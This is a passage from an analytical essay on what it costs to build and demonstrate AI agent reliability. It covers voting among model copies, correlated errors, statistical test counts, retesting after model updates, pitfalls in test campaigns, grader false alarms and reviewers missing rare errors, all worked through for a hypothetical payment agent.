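### Voting, and the mistakes that copies share

A company can also add nines without finding any failures, by running several copies of a system and taking the majority answer. If three copies each get 1% of inputs wrong, independently of each other, the majority is wrong only when at least two copies are. This happens with probability 3p² − 2p³, where p is the error rate of one copy, or about 0.03% of the time. Tripling the computing therefore adds one and a half nines. Each further pair of copies adds roughly the same number, so the cost per nine stays about constant,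 as in Karpathy's rule.

Adding copies helps less if some inputs make every copy fail. Suppose each copy still fails on 1% of inputs, but 0.1% of inputs make all of them fail and the remaining failures are independent.

| Copies | Vote fails, all failures independent | Vote fails, 0.1% of inputs fool every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.030% | 0.124% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.100% |

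No number of copies gets the failure rate below 0.1%. Three copies are still well worth the cost for the payment agent if it starts at two nines. The company can run two copies and add a third only when they disagree, because a third vote can't change the result when the first two match. Disagreements happen on about 2% of requests, and the extra copies add about $0.51 per payment, or $510,000 a year. Even with the shared failures, wrong payments fall from 10,000 a year to about 1,240, which saves $4.4 million. Using five copies would cost at least another $500,000 a year and save less than $120,000.

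The system's reliability therefore depends on how often copies fail together. In Butler and Finelli's example, three versions of a program run once a second, and each fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, the chance that the vote fails within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. If nothing is known about how their failures overlap, that chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

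Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. Butler and Finelli report that the experiment ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of inputs, but versions failed together much more often than chance would predict, and the experimenters rejected independence with 99% confidence. Other researchers later confirmed the result. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the overlap to programmers reading an ambiguous specification the same way, choosing similar designs and reasoning alike. It also warns that programs whose code looks very different can still fail on the same inputs.

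*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents, varying the agent, the underlying model and the programming language. Groups of programs that voted were more reliable on average than single programs. That doesn't show their failures were independent, since voting also helps in the right-hand column of the table above, up to a point. But producing the versions is clearly cheaper now. Knight and Leveson needed 27 human-written programs, while a company can now generate as many versions as it likes.

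A company that takes a vote among the best models from different developers, to avoid shared mistakes, may get less diversity than it expects. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more on their errors, but so did more accurate models, even if they had neither in common.

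When two of three models give the same wrong answer, that answer wins the vote. If their wrong answers differ, there is no majority, and the system can stop and ask a person. The 60% figure doesn't measure how often two models are wrong at the same time, so it can't replace the 0.1% in the table. A company has to measure that rate on its own inputs.

Forecasting gives a more direct idea of how much benefit is lost when models make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. Earlier research put the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging n equally good forecasts whose errors have correlation ρ leaves a share ρ + (1 − ρ)/n of a single forecast's error variance. Averaging three forecasts therefore cuts the variance by two thirds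 if their errors are independent, but by only about 15% if the correlation is 0.77. Some of the models' correlation may come from the questions, since a surprising event misleads all forecasters, and the human figure comes from different questions.

Disagreement is still useful as a warning. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* describes a test of six methods for catching errors in records extracted by language models. Voting and self-correction didn't recover any accuracy, but they identified doubtful records, which the system could hold back. A payment company that does this will make fewer wrong payments, but somebody has to review the payments it holds back, so part of the building cost becomes a review cost.

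### A million steps without an error

Voting works far better on random errors, which differ from one attempt to the next. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and their system made all of them correctly.

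For each move, the researchers made a new call to a language model and gave it the current position, the previous move and the strategy to follow. They repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. They also discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, as these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

Voting sharply reduces the error rate. Suppose each attempt at a move has a probability p = 0.2% of being wrong, attempts are independent, and all wrong attempts at a move give the same answer. The chance that the wrong answer is the first to lead by k votes is 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). With k = 3, that is about 8 in a billion, which leaves less than a 1% chance of any error in a million moves. Without voting, the model would almost certainly make an error within the first few thousand. Voting takes about three calls per move, so roughly three times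 the computing raises reliability from 2.7 nines per step to about eight.

The task was unusually well suited to this method. Each move was tiny and had one correct answer, so a program could compare votes exactly. The model didn't have to plan, because the researchers supplied the strategy. Most importantly, the model had to be right more often than wrong on every kind of position. If it had usually chosen the wrong move in even one position, voting would have made that mistake almost certain. Few paid jobs divide into steps like these, and ten copies of the payment agent may all misread the same badly scanned invoice.

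### How AI agents have fared

Agents that do more ordinary work have improved unevenly. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Leaving those out raised the agents' accuracy considerably, so errors in the test had caused some of their apparent failures.

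Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of data. They asked the agents how confident they were, and combined the results into a reliability score that averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while the reliability score rose only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

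This score doesn't count nines, which depend only on the failure rate. An agent that fails on fewer tasks has become more reliable in that sense, even if its remaining failures are as erratic as before. The measure of consistency is the average over tasks of (2s − 1)², where s is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance of success on every task scores 0.04, though both have the same failure rate.

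Most agents scored poorly on this measure, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This is partly good news for a company that wants to add another nine, because voting can remove failures that come and go between attempts, as long as the agent is right more than half the time and the company can compare the proposed actions before carrying one out. Voting won't help if the agent fails on the same tasks every time, so the agent itself needs to be repaired in that case.

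Another cheap way to gain a nine would be to let the agent hand over to people the tasks it expects to get wrong. If nine in ten of its failures were among the 5% of tasks on which it was least confident, handing over those tasks would cut its mistakes to a tenth. Newer models became better at estimating their overall success rate, but they were not nearly as good at identifying which tasks they had failed. On τ-bench, the benchmark closest to the payment agent's work, most models' confidence predicted failure no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

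The agents handled broken tools well but sometimes failed when the same instruction was reworded, especially on GAIA. A payment company can reduce this problem at little cost by sending the agent requests through a fixed form instead of free text.

The researchers ran each task only five times, which is too few to reveal a rare failure. They used one set-up per benchmark, so a better one might have given different results. They also turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers where they could, which may have made those agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. METR's November time-horizon figures suggest that success rates on long tasks have kept rising since then, but they don't measure whether an agent's remaining failures are predictable.

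### Building a nine can be cheaper than showing it

The cheapest way to add a nine is often to take a decision away from the model. In the test that InfoQ describes, systems gained more from replacing generated answers with fixed lookups than from adding layers of checks. The payment agent, for example, can choose a supplier from an approved list, and ordinary software can fill in the account number and block payments to anyone else.

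Suppose the agent is at three nines, 90% of its wrong payments go to accounts that aren't on the list, and an engineer can add the lookup for $10,000. The fourth nine then costs $10,000 to build, but to demonstrate it by testing, the company needs about 30,000 clean tests, which cost $165,000.

The gap between the cost of a change and the cost of testing it widens at higher levels of reliability. A lookup of this kind blocks a payment to an unlisted account whether the agent would attempt one every day or once in ten years, so the engineer doesn't have to wait for the failure to happen. A similar change to an agent with five nines might still cost about $10,000, but the tests to show that it had reached six nines would cost $16.5 million.

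Design changes can't supply every nine so cheaply. Someone has to foresee the failure that each change prevents, and after a few such changes most of the remaining failures will be ones that nobody foresaw, such as fraud by a supplier on the approved list. To find each of those, the company again has to wait for about 1/p inputs. It may also wrongly believe that it has built a nine. Butler and Finelli imagine versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours and that fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times more often than if their failures were independent. A team could test them for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and conclude that the backups were far better than they were.

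## How many tests it takes to show a failure rate

When failures are rare, passing a single test is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that is too unreliable would probably pass it too. An agent that makes one wrong payment in 1,000 gets any given test request right 99.9% of the time, so it takes a long run of tests without a failure to show that an agent is better than that.

Suppose an agent fails at rate p, and a tester draws n requests independently from the operational profile. The agent passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs enough passing tests that an agent with rate p would pass them all no more than 5% of the time. This requires (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(1/0.05)/(−ln(1 − p)). The numerator is about 3, and the denominator is very nearly p when p is small, so the tester needs about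 3/p tests. For other confidence levels the number is about ln(1/α)/p, where α is the accepted chance of passing an agent that fails at rate p.

Better statistics alone can't reduce the number of clean tests needed. Any rule that accepts an agent after n clean tests has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of accepting a bad agent with failure rate p, because the agent can pass by luck. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 99% confidence, Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, calculate that the classical method requires 4,603 clean tests and a Bayesian method that starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely requires 4,602. A tester can reduce the number only by using other knowledge, such as which inputs are prone to fail, as importance sampling does.

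| Nines to show | Clean tests, 95% confidence | Payment agent's bill | Yearly saving from this nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | $1,650 | |
| 3 | 3,000 | $16,500 | $4,500,000 |
| 4 | 30,000 | $165,000 | $450,000 |
| 5 | 300,000 | $1,650,000 | $45,000 |

Each further nine costs ten times as much to show and saves a tenth as much, so the savings take a hundred times as long to cover the cost. The payment company would recover the cost of showing the third nine in less than two days, the fourth in about four months, and the fifth in 37 years.

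Raising the confidence level adds far fewer tests than adding a nine of reliability. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives 4.6/p tests without a failure for 99% confidence, about 50% more than for 95%. Reaching 99.9% confidence takes 6.9/p.

Littlewood and Wright also point out that a limit on the failure rate isn't the figure an operator most wants, which is the chance that the system will get through the coming year without failing. On their Bayesian assumption, after n clean tests the chance that the next m uses are all clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 30,000 clean tests, the payment agent has about a 50% chance of handling the next 30,000 payments, or 11 days' work, without a mistake, and about a 3% chance of going a whole year without one.

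### The same row at published prices

The payment agent's computing cost of $0.50 per test is an invented figure, and real agents' costs vary enormously. The table below recalculates the four-nines row using costs from three benchmarks published in 2026. It counts only computing, because programs do most of the grading on such benchmarks.

| Task | Model | Price per run | 30,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
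| Construction finance | Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.29 | $8,600 |
| Building 3D scenes | Sol | $1.01 | $30,000 |
| Building 3D scenes | Opus | $21.17 | $635,000 |
| Technical jobs of up to three hours | GPT-5.6 Sol | $67.60 | $2.0 million |
| Technical jobs of up to three hours | GPT-6 Astra | $397.16 | $11.9 million |

The finance tasks, from *CFAgentBench* (2026), are the closest to the payment agent's work. A full round of 40 tasks, with five attempts at each, would cost about $57 at Anthropic's list prices. The cost is low partly because the round has too few runs to show high reliability. Even if all 200 runs were independent and none failed, they would not be enough to show two nines (99%).

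*Frontier3DBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sol scored higher than Anthropic's Opus on the 3D tasks at about a twentieth of the price. A company should therefore compare models before paying for a long test campaign, since the total cost rises in proportion to the price per run.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the most expensive runs. It tests agents on 77 long jobs, such as repairing scientific software. Its prices leave out the discounts that AI companies give for text they have already processed, so the true bill would be lower. GPT-6 Astra's runs cost an average of $664 when it failed the job and $101 when it solved it. An agent worth testing for four nines would solve nearly every job, so at $101 a run the test would cost $3 million, though that could be too low if the solved jobs were just easier. On tasks this long, computing would probably cost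 more than the experts do, the reverse of the payment agent's case.

### Passing takes a better system than the test can show

An agent that fails exactly 1 in 10,000 times has only a 5% chance of passing 30,000 tests in a row. Requiring a run like this is meant to reject such an agent, but it also rejects many better ones. An agent with half that failure rate passes all the tests 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it passes 74% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, the failure rate has to be about 28 times lower than 1 in 10,000. A team should therefore plan to build an agent with about one more nine of reliability than it intends to show.

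Kim and colleagues measured two models on one type of arithmetic problem. With a majority vote over 16 answers, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.0254% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.0614% of the time, so both have three nines of reliability on those problems. Yet in 3,000 tests, gpt-oss-20b would have a 47% chance of no failures, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B only 16%.

The tester can allow some failures by running more tests. At 95% confidence, a plan that permits one failure needs about 4.7/p tests, and a plan that permits two needs about 6.3/p. The next table applies these plans to the payment agent at four nines.

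| Failures allowed | Tests | Cost | Passes if twice as good as the limit | Passes if ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | $165,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | $261,000 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | $347,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 10 | 170,000 | $933,000 | 77% | Over 99.9% |

Allowing one failure is worth the expense for an agent whose failure rate is a tenth of the limit. An agent with half the permitted failure rate needs a far longer test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a standard formula for this case. About 32/p tests are needed for such an agent to pass 95% of the time and one at the limit to pass only 5% of the time. Those tests would cost the payment company $1.7 million. Improving the agent is usually cheaper, especially if a $10,000 lookup can add the extra nine.

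*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many test failures buyers of AI control software can accept when they can't see inside it. To show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, a buyer needs 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two. With 1,202 runs the buyer can accept 50 failures, an observed rate of 4.2%, so systems only slightly better than the limit can pass the longest test.

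### Measuring the rate costs more than limiting it

Some decisions need an estimate of the failure rate as well as an upper limit. The company might want to know whether a new version fails 30% more often than the old one. The relative error of an estimated rate is about 1/√k, where k is the number of failures seen. An error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, which means about 100/p tests if the failure rate is p. Kim and colleagues give a figure of 10 million tests for five nines. At $5.50 each, those tests would cost the payment company $55 million.

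The 10% here is one standard error. If the company wants to be 95% sure that its estimate is within 10% of the truth, Wiesbrock's formula gives about 384/p tests, nearly four times as many.

Few buyers should pay for this testing before release, because at four nines, a year of live payments produces about 100 failures. If the company hears about all of them, it can estimate the failure rate without paying for tests.

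### Testing again after a repair

A failure during a test can also reveal a fault that the team will want to fix. Littlewood and Wright met this problem with software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The operator had offered to show that the software failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands by running 5,000 simulated demands without a failure. If the software did fail, the regulator would require a repair, and the question was how long the next test should be.

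One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. This gives no credit for earlier successes, but it also ignores what the failure suggests about the software. A failure on the third demand suggests that the developers did poor work or that the problem is hard.

Littlewood and Wright's first rule counts all demands since the start of testing and treats any failure as if the fault had not been repaired. To show the same limit at 99% confidence, the software needs a total of 6,635 demands if it fails once, 8,402 if it fails twice and 18,778 if it fails nine times. If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the software must pass another 5,635 demands, which is more than the original test required. If it comes on the last demand of the original test, the software must pass another 2,033.

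The rule assumes that a repair doesn't introduce a new fault, as its inventors acknowledge. That assumption is often defensible when an engineer corrects one line of code, but usually not when a developer retrains a model. After retraining, the tests passed earlier should count for little or nothing, though the failure should still be treated as a warning.

### What updates do to the bill

Suppose the payment agent gets a new model four times a year, and each new version voids the old evidence. Showing four nines then costs $660,000 a year, which is more than the $450,000 that the fourth nine saves. With two releases a year, the tests would cost $330,000, and the company could still save money overall. At three nines, even four releases a year require only $66,000 of tests, far less than the $4.5 million that the third nine saves.

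Even this comparison overstates the value of testing, because an agent with four nines saves the money whether or not anyone has shown that it has them. Testing is worth its cost only if it stops the company from releasing a worse version, or if somebody else demands the evidence. If a release slipped from four nines to three and stayed in use for three months, it would cost an extra $112,500 in wrong payments, which is less than the $165,000 test that might have caught it. A run of 3,000 tests would catch the same slip 95% of the time for $16,500. The company could therefore give every release the short test and pay for the long one only if its auditor will then end compulsory review. In that case the fourth nine is worth $4.95 million a year, which easily covers four full campaigns.

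Developers also test many versions that they never release. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of one pass over a public agent benchmark at several hundred dollars to more than $2,200 for leading models, and a development cycle can involve dozens of passes. The payment company could run its long test campaigns only on versions it has already decided to release.

Test results sometimes remain valid after an update, most clearly when the change cannot turn a correct payment into a wrong one. If engineers add a rule that only blocks payments, every test that produced no wrong payments before will still produce none, although they should check separately that the rule doesn't block too many.

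A change may also affect only one kind of request. Suppose foreign invoices make up 5% of the mix, and a separate program sends them to their own copy of the agent. If engineers rewrite only that copy's instructions, the other 95% of the old tests still apply to the system in use. The company can replace the 1,500 foreign tests out of 30,000 for $8,250, and if the new tests show no failures, it can make the same claim as before.

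A new model offers no such boundary, since it may behave differently on any request. The company can still reuse its test requests. If the new model proposes the same payment that an expert already approved, nobody needs to grade it again, so repeating all 30,000 tests costs $15,000 in computing plus $5 for each payment that has changed. But if developers have used these requests to fix the agent, the results will make it look better than it is. To prevent this, the company has to keep the test set away from the developers and replace any request they have seen.

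A supplier may instead offer evidence from other customers, such as a billion requests handled without complaint. According to SARS's *Software Reliability Evaluation*, a chapter from a British engineering manual, a product's history is valid evidence if its past uses cover the typical inputs well and good record-keeping has captured users' problems. It adds that very few commercial suppliers will share their failure data. Ladkin is stricter and requires the past mix of inputs to be identical to the future one. In his example, a client wants to show that an operating system fails less than once in 10 million hours, and has logs of 100 million hours without a failure. Ladkin concludes that even with these logs the claim is close to impossible to establish, because the exact sequence of inputs between switching on and shutting down has probably never occurred twice. A general-purpose AI model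 serving many different firms raises much the same difficulty.

### How a test campaign goes wrong

All these numbers are calculated as if each test were a toss of a biased coin. Some safety engineers object that software doesn't behave like one, since a program with a bug fails every time it receives an input that triggers the bug. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that the critics' examples break conditions that the coin-toss model requires. The reply seems right, because chance can enter through the choice of inputs even if the program is predictable. But the numbers then hold only if the tests meet those conditions, and a test campaign can easily break them.

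The test inputs may not match real use. Wiesbrock imagines two testers who measure the same picture-recognition program at 94% and 86% accuracy, because one tests mostly pictures of cats and the other mostly pictures of dogs. For the actual mix of cats and dogs in Germany, the program's accuracy is 90.7%. At this level of accuracy, reweighting each tester's results to match that mix would correct the error.

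When the target has many nines, the problem is kinds of input that the tests rarely include. Suppose 2% of real payment requests involve a change of bank details, but only 30 of the 30,000 test requests do. Even if all 30 pass, the failure rate on such requests could still be 5%. That would add 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate, ten times the limit at four nines. Ladkin describes software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The supplier's records will usually contain no examples of that combination, so a new customer whose data include it will see failures that nobody could have expected from the records.

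Choosing tests by how hard they look to people doesn't solve this. In *CFAgentBench*, the easiest tasks for humans, which involved holding back payments, were the hardest for the AI agents, and none of the three agents got any of them right five times out of five. To detect a mismatch before release, the company can sort its tests and its live records into the same types and compare each type's share of the two sets. Some dependencies won't appear in either the tests or the records. Ladkin describes a case in which developers assured assessors that a program didn't use GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

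Another mistake is to count near-identical tests as independent. Kim and colleagues found that 86% of one model's failures on a recipe problem occurred when the recipe's ratio contained a single cup of water. Thousands of variations without that value would reveal little about the model's failure rate. Repeated runs of the same task also add less evidence than independent tests. Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, has 89 tasks. Each agent attempts every task five times, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), so its 445 runs cover only 89 different tasks.

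The finance benchmark illustrates how little repeated tests can add. The model DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded on 67% of single attempts. If its attempts had been independent, it would have succeeded five times in a row on about 14% of tasks, but it did so on 38%. Suppose the payment company reaches 3,000 tests by running 100 invoices 30 times each, and the agent's failures are systematic. Those runs then provide about as much evidence as 100 tests, enough to show a failure rate below 3%. A reviewer can spot this by asking how many different invoices, suppliers and layouts the tests contained, and whether repeated runs nearly always agreed.

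Runs can also influence each other. If an agent keeps notes between requests, or if all the tests share one database, an early run can make later ones easier. GS and colleagues restart their simulator in a fresh random state before each run to avoid this. If shuffling the order of the tests changes the results, earlier runs are affecting later ones.

Teams may also keep testing until the result looks good. An agent exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a test that allows no failures, but a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts if the team can restart after each failure without repairing anything. Littlewood and Wright note that any system would pass eventually. Extending a failed test has a smaller effect. If a team plans 3/p tests with no failures, sees one failure and continues to 4.7/p tests in total, the chance of accepting an agent at the limit rises from 5% to 7.6%. A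 further extension to 6.3/p after a second failure raises it to 9.4%. Littlewood and Wright's own rule permits extensions, because a Bayesian calculation depends only on the totals, but a company that has promised its auditor a 5% error rate has to include any extensions in its test plan.

Testing many candidates has the same effect. If a company tests 20 models whose failure rates are all exactly at the limit, it can expect one to pass by luck. GS and colleagues test one system under nine conditions and correct for this by dividing the permitted error among the nine. For 95% confidence overall, each test then needs 5.2/p runs without a failure instead of 3/p.

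Both problems show up as an unreported test campaign or a number of tests that doesn't match the plan. A reviewer should ask for a record of every run since the developers froze the version, and for a plan dated before the first run. The standards organisation ASTM has a shorthand for such plans, in which R99C90 means demonstrating 99% reliability with 90% confidence. The plan must also state the number of tests and how many failures are allowed.

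Finally, testers may be tempted to redefine a failure after seeing one. In the payment company's four-nines test, reclassifying one failure as a faulty test saves 17,400 more tests, or $96,000. Even a small change in the definition of success can substantially change the measured rate. Li and colleagues' best agent solved 48.1% of its jobs if a score of 0.95 out of 1 counted as success, and 42.9% if only a perfect score did.

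GS and colleagues give a more extreme example, a simulated walking robot that fails a run if its total safety violations exceed a set allowance. Under deliberate disturbances, the upper limit on its failure rate averaged 80% with an allowance of 25, the value used in training. It averaged 38% with an allowance of 50 and 3.2% with an allowance of 100, the value the researchers chose for certification. Only the last figure meets their 5% requirement. They publish the whole range, so a buyer can see how much the result depends on the allowance.

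A team can legitimately discard a test if the test itself is faulty and the team has checked the tests the agent passed for the same fault. If nearly all the discarded runs are failures, the team has probably checked only the failures.

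## What expert review costs when failures are rare

The more reliable an AI system becomes, the more of its outputs an expert has to read to find a mistake. The payment company's expert spends 5 minutes on each output, at a cost of $5, so finding one failure by reading random outputs costs an average of $5/p, where p is the failure rate.

| Nines | Outputs read per failure found | Expert's time | Cost per failure found |
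|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 8.3 hours | $500 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 83 hours | $5,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 833 hours | $50,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 8,333 hours | $500,000 |

At four nines, an expert works for about five months to find one wrong payment, and the company pays $50,000 to prevent a $500 loss. Checking every payment would take more than 40 experts all year, and each would find two or three mistakes.

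Failures also become expensive as training material. A developer who wants 1,000 real failures, to retrain the agent or to teach another model to spot mistakes, would pay $500,000 at two nines and $50 million at four. At four nines, collecting them would take ten years of payments. Failures of early versions are cheap to find, so it makes sense to save them, though a later version may fail in different ways.

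In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out how long a person should spend checking an AI's draft. In this model, the chance of finding a mistake within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find a mistake that is there. If a missed mistake leads to c minutes of later work and a caught one takes R minutes to repair, checking takes more time than it saves once the error rate falls below κ/(c − R). A wrong payment costs as much as 500 minutes of the expert's time, so c = 500. With κ = 5 and R = 10, the threshold is about 1%, close to the 1 in 100 that the simpler calculation gave.

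Above the threshold, a better AI shortens the ideal checking time, but a worker who checks for that long leaves as many errors in the finished work as before, until checking stops altogether. This holds only if the worker knows the AI's true error rate. In an experiment, Lijo sometimes told an AI reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value. The reviewer then checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate.

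### False alarms put a floor under the measured rate

Every grader misses some real failures and flags some correct outputs as failures. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false alarm rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that it flags. If the true failure rate is p, the failure rate it measures is ps + (1 − p)f.

Suppose an AI grader catches 90% of wrong payments and mistakenly flags 0.5% of correct ones. An agent with four nines of reliability gets 100 of every million payments wrong. The grader flags 90 of those, plus about 5,000 correct payments, so counting every flag as a failure makes the agent's failure rate look about fifty times as high as it is.

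| Nines | True failure rate | Measured failure rate | Share of flags that are real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.40% | 65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.59% | 15% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.509% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.501% | 0.2% |

A grader that wrongly fails 0.5% of correct runs can't, on its own, show more than about 2.3 nines of reliability, even for a perfect agent. A four-nines claim requires 30,000 tests without a failure, and this grader would wrongly fail about 150 of them.

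Hospitals already have this problem with conditions that are much more common than rare AI failures. *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, describes an approved program that detects blood clots in the lungs with 94% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate. In a hospital where 3% of patients have such clots, 63% of the program's flags are false.

A tester can try to subtract the false alarms. If m is the measured rate, the formula above gives p = (m − f)/(s − f). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with s and f estimated from human-labelled outputs. The correction works well at two nines, but at four nines, a tester who believes that f is 0.51% when it is really 0.50% will estimate a failure rate below zero. To get the standard error of f down to half the true failure rate, the company would need about 2 million outputs already known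 to be correct, which would cost $10 million to label at the expert's rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction gets less stable as graders get worse, and can leave a larger error than the uncorrected rate.

Having the expert read the flagged payments is far cheaper. Reading 5,090 of them takes 424 hours and costs $25,450, or about $283 for each of the 90 failures found. If the expert also wrongly marks 0.5% of correct payments as failures, independently of the grader, about 25 false alarms remain. A third check of every payment the expert marked as a failure would cost less than $600.

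The second review doesn't find the ten failures that the grader missed. They are among roughly 995,000 unflagged payments, where finding one by reading payments at random costs about $500,000. The company also can't tell how many failures the grader missed, because ninety confirmed failures could mean that the agent made 100 mistakes and the grader caught 90% of them, or that it made 180 and the grader caught half.

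### Wrong answers in the answer key

When a program grades a test against an answer key, errors in the key can make correct answers look like failures. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked questions from fifteen benchmarks, most of which were considered too easy for the best models. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model appeared to get wrong.

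Reviewers checked a sample of 300 school maths problems from the SVAMP benchmark, threw out 27 as flawed and corrected the answers to three more. The average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3, so flaws in the benchmark had caused 77% of the apparent errors. On GSM8K, a harder set of maths problems, the average fell from 10.1 to 5.2. On most of the benchmarks reviewed, more than half of the apparent errors disappeared.

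The remaining errors were real mistakes by the models, and almost every model made some on almost every benchmark. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so those counts are weak evidence about today's systems. The faulty questions matter more now, because better models make fewer mistakes while the answer key's mistakes stay the same. A model that made no mistakes might still have appeared to fail about 5% of the original SVAMP questions.

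The payment company can clean its own key in the same way. If 0.5% of the expected answers in a 30,000-request test are wrong, a good agent will disagree with the key about 150 times, and a second reading of those cases costs $750. But Vendrow and colleagues point out that their method misses any wrong answer in the key that the models also give.

### People miss what they rarely see

The calculations so far have assumed that the expert notices every wrong payment. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested how well experts do when faults are rare. Over nine months they added 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists. About 1% of the images the radiologists saw in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 images in a laboratory,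 where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways too, but the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 29 publications on searches for rare targets. It found that when targets are rare, people are more willing to decide that nothing is there, but rarity doesn't consistently affect how well they tell targets from non-targets. Professionals were as prone to this as novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so publication bias may have inflated the average. Few of the studies tested targets that appeared less than 1% of the time, and wrong payments at four nines are a hundred times rarer than that.

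Checking a payment against an invoice differs from searching an image and may be easier, but reviewers of text also miss many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors reading AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

If the payment company's expert misses 30% of the failures, the cost of finding one at four nines rises from $50,000 to about $71,000. The test campaign also has to grow, from 30,000 clean tests to about 43,000, because a test looks clean when the expert misses a failure in it.

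Adding more reviewers may not help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51.1% of those images, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. As with copies of an AI model, voting reinforced a mistake that most voters shared.

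Epping and colleagues also tried remedies with 290 people on a commercial labelling platform. A third of the images were test items that gave immediate feedback, and a fifth of the other, unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. When half of the test items showed cancerous cells instead of a fifth, people missed fewer of them in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. Another remedy was to ask for probabilities instead of yes or no, average nine people's answers and correct for the group's excessive caution. This cut the group's misses from 28% to about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%.

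Feedback on ordinary work could make reviewers even less willing to report errors. Caruso and colleagues found that immediate feedback on every item had this effect on people looking for a rare target, probably because it kept confirming that targets were rare. A company that wants reviewers to stay alert should therefore mix in payments it knows are wrong and give feedback on those.

Computer aids cause another kind of miss. According to Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, software that marks suspected cancers helps readers when it is accurate, but when it fails, readers miss more cancers and raise more false alarms. Warning readers that the software can fail may not be enough. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, strong warnings reduced false alarms but not misses when cancers were rare.

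### What happened to review when output doubled

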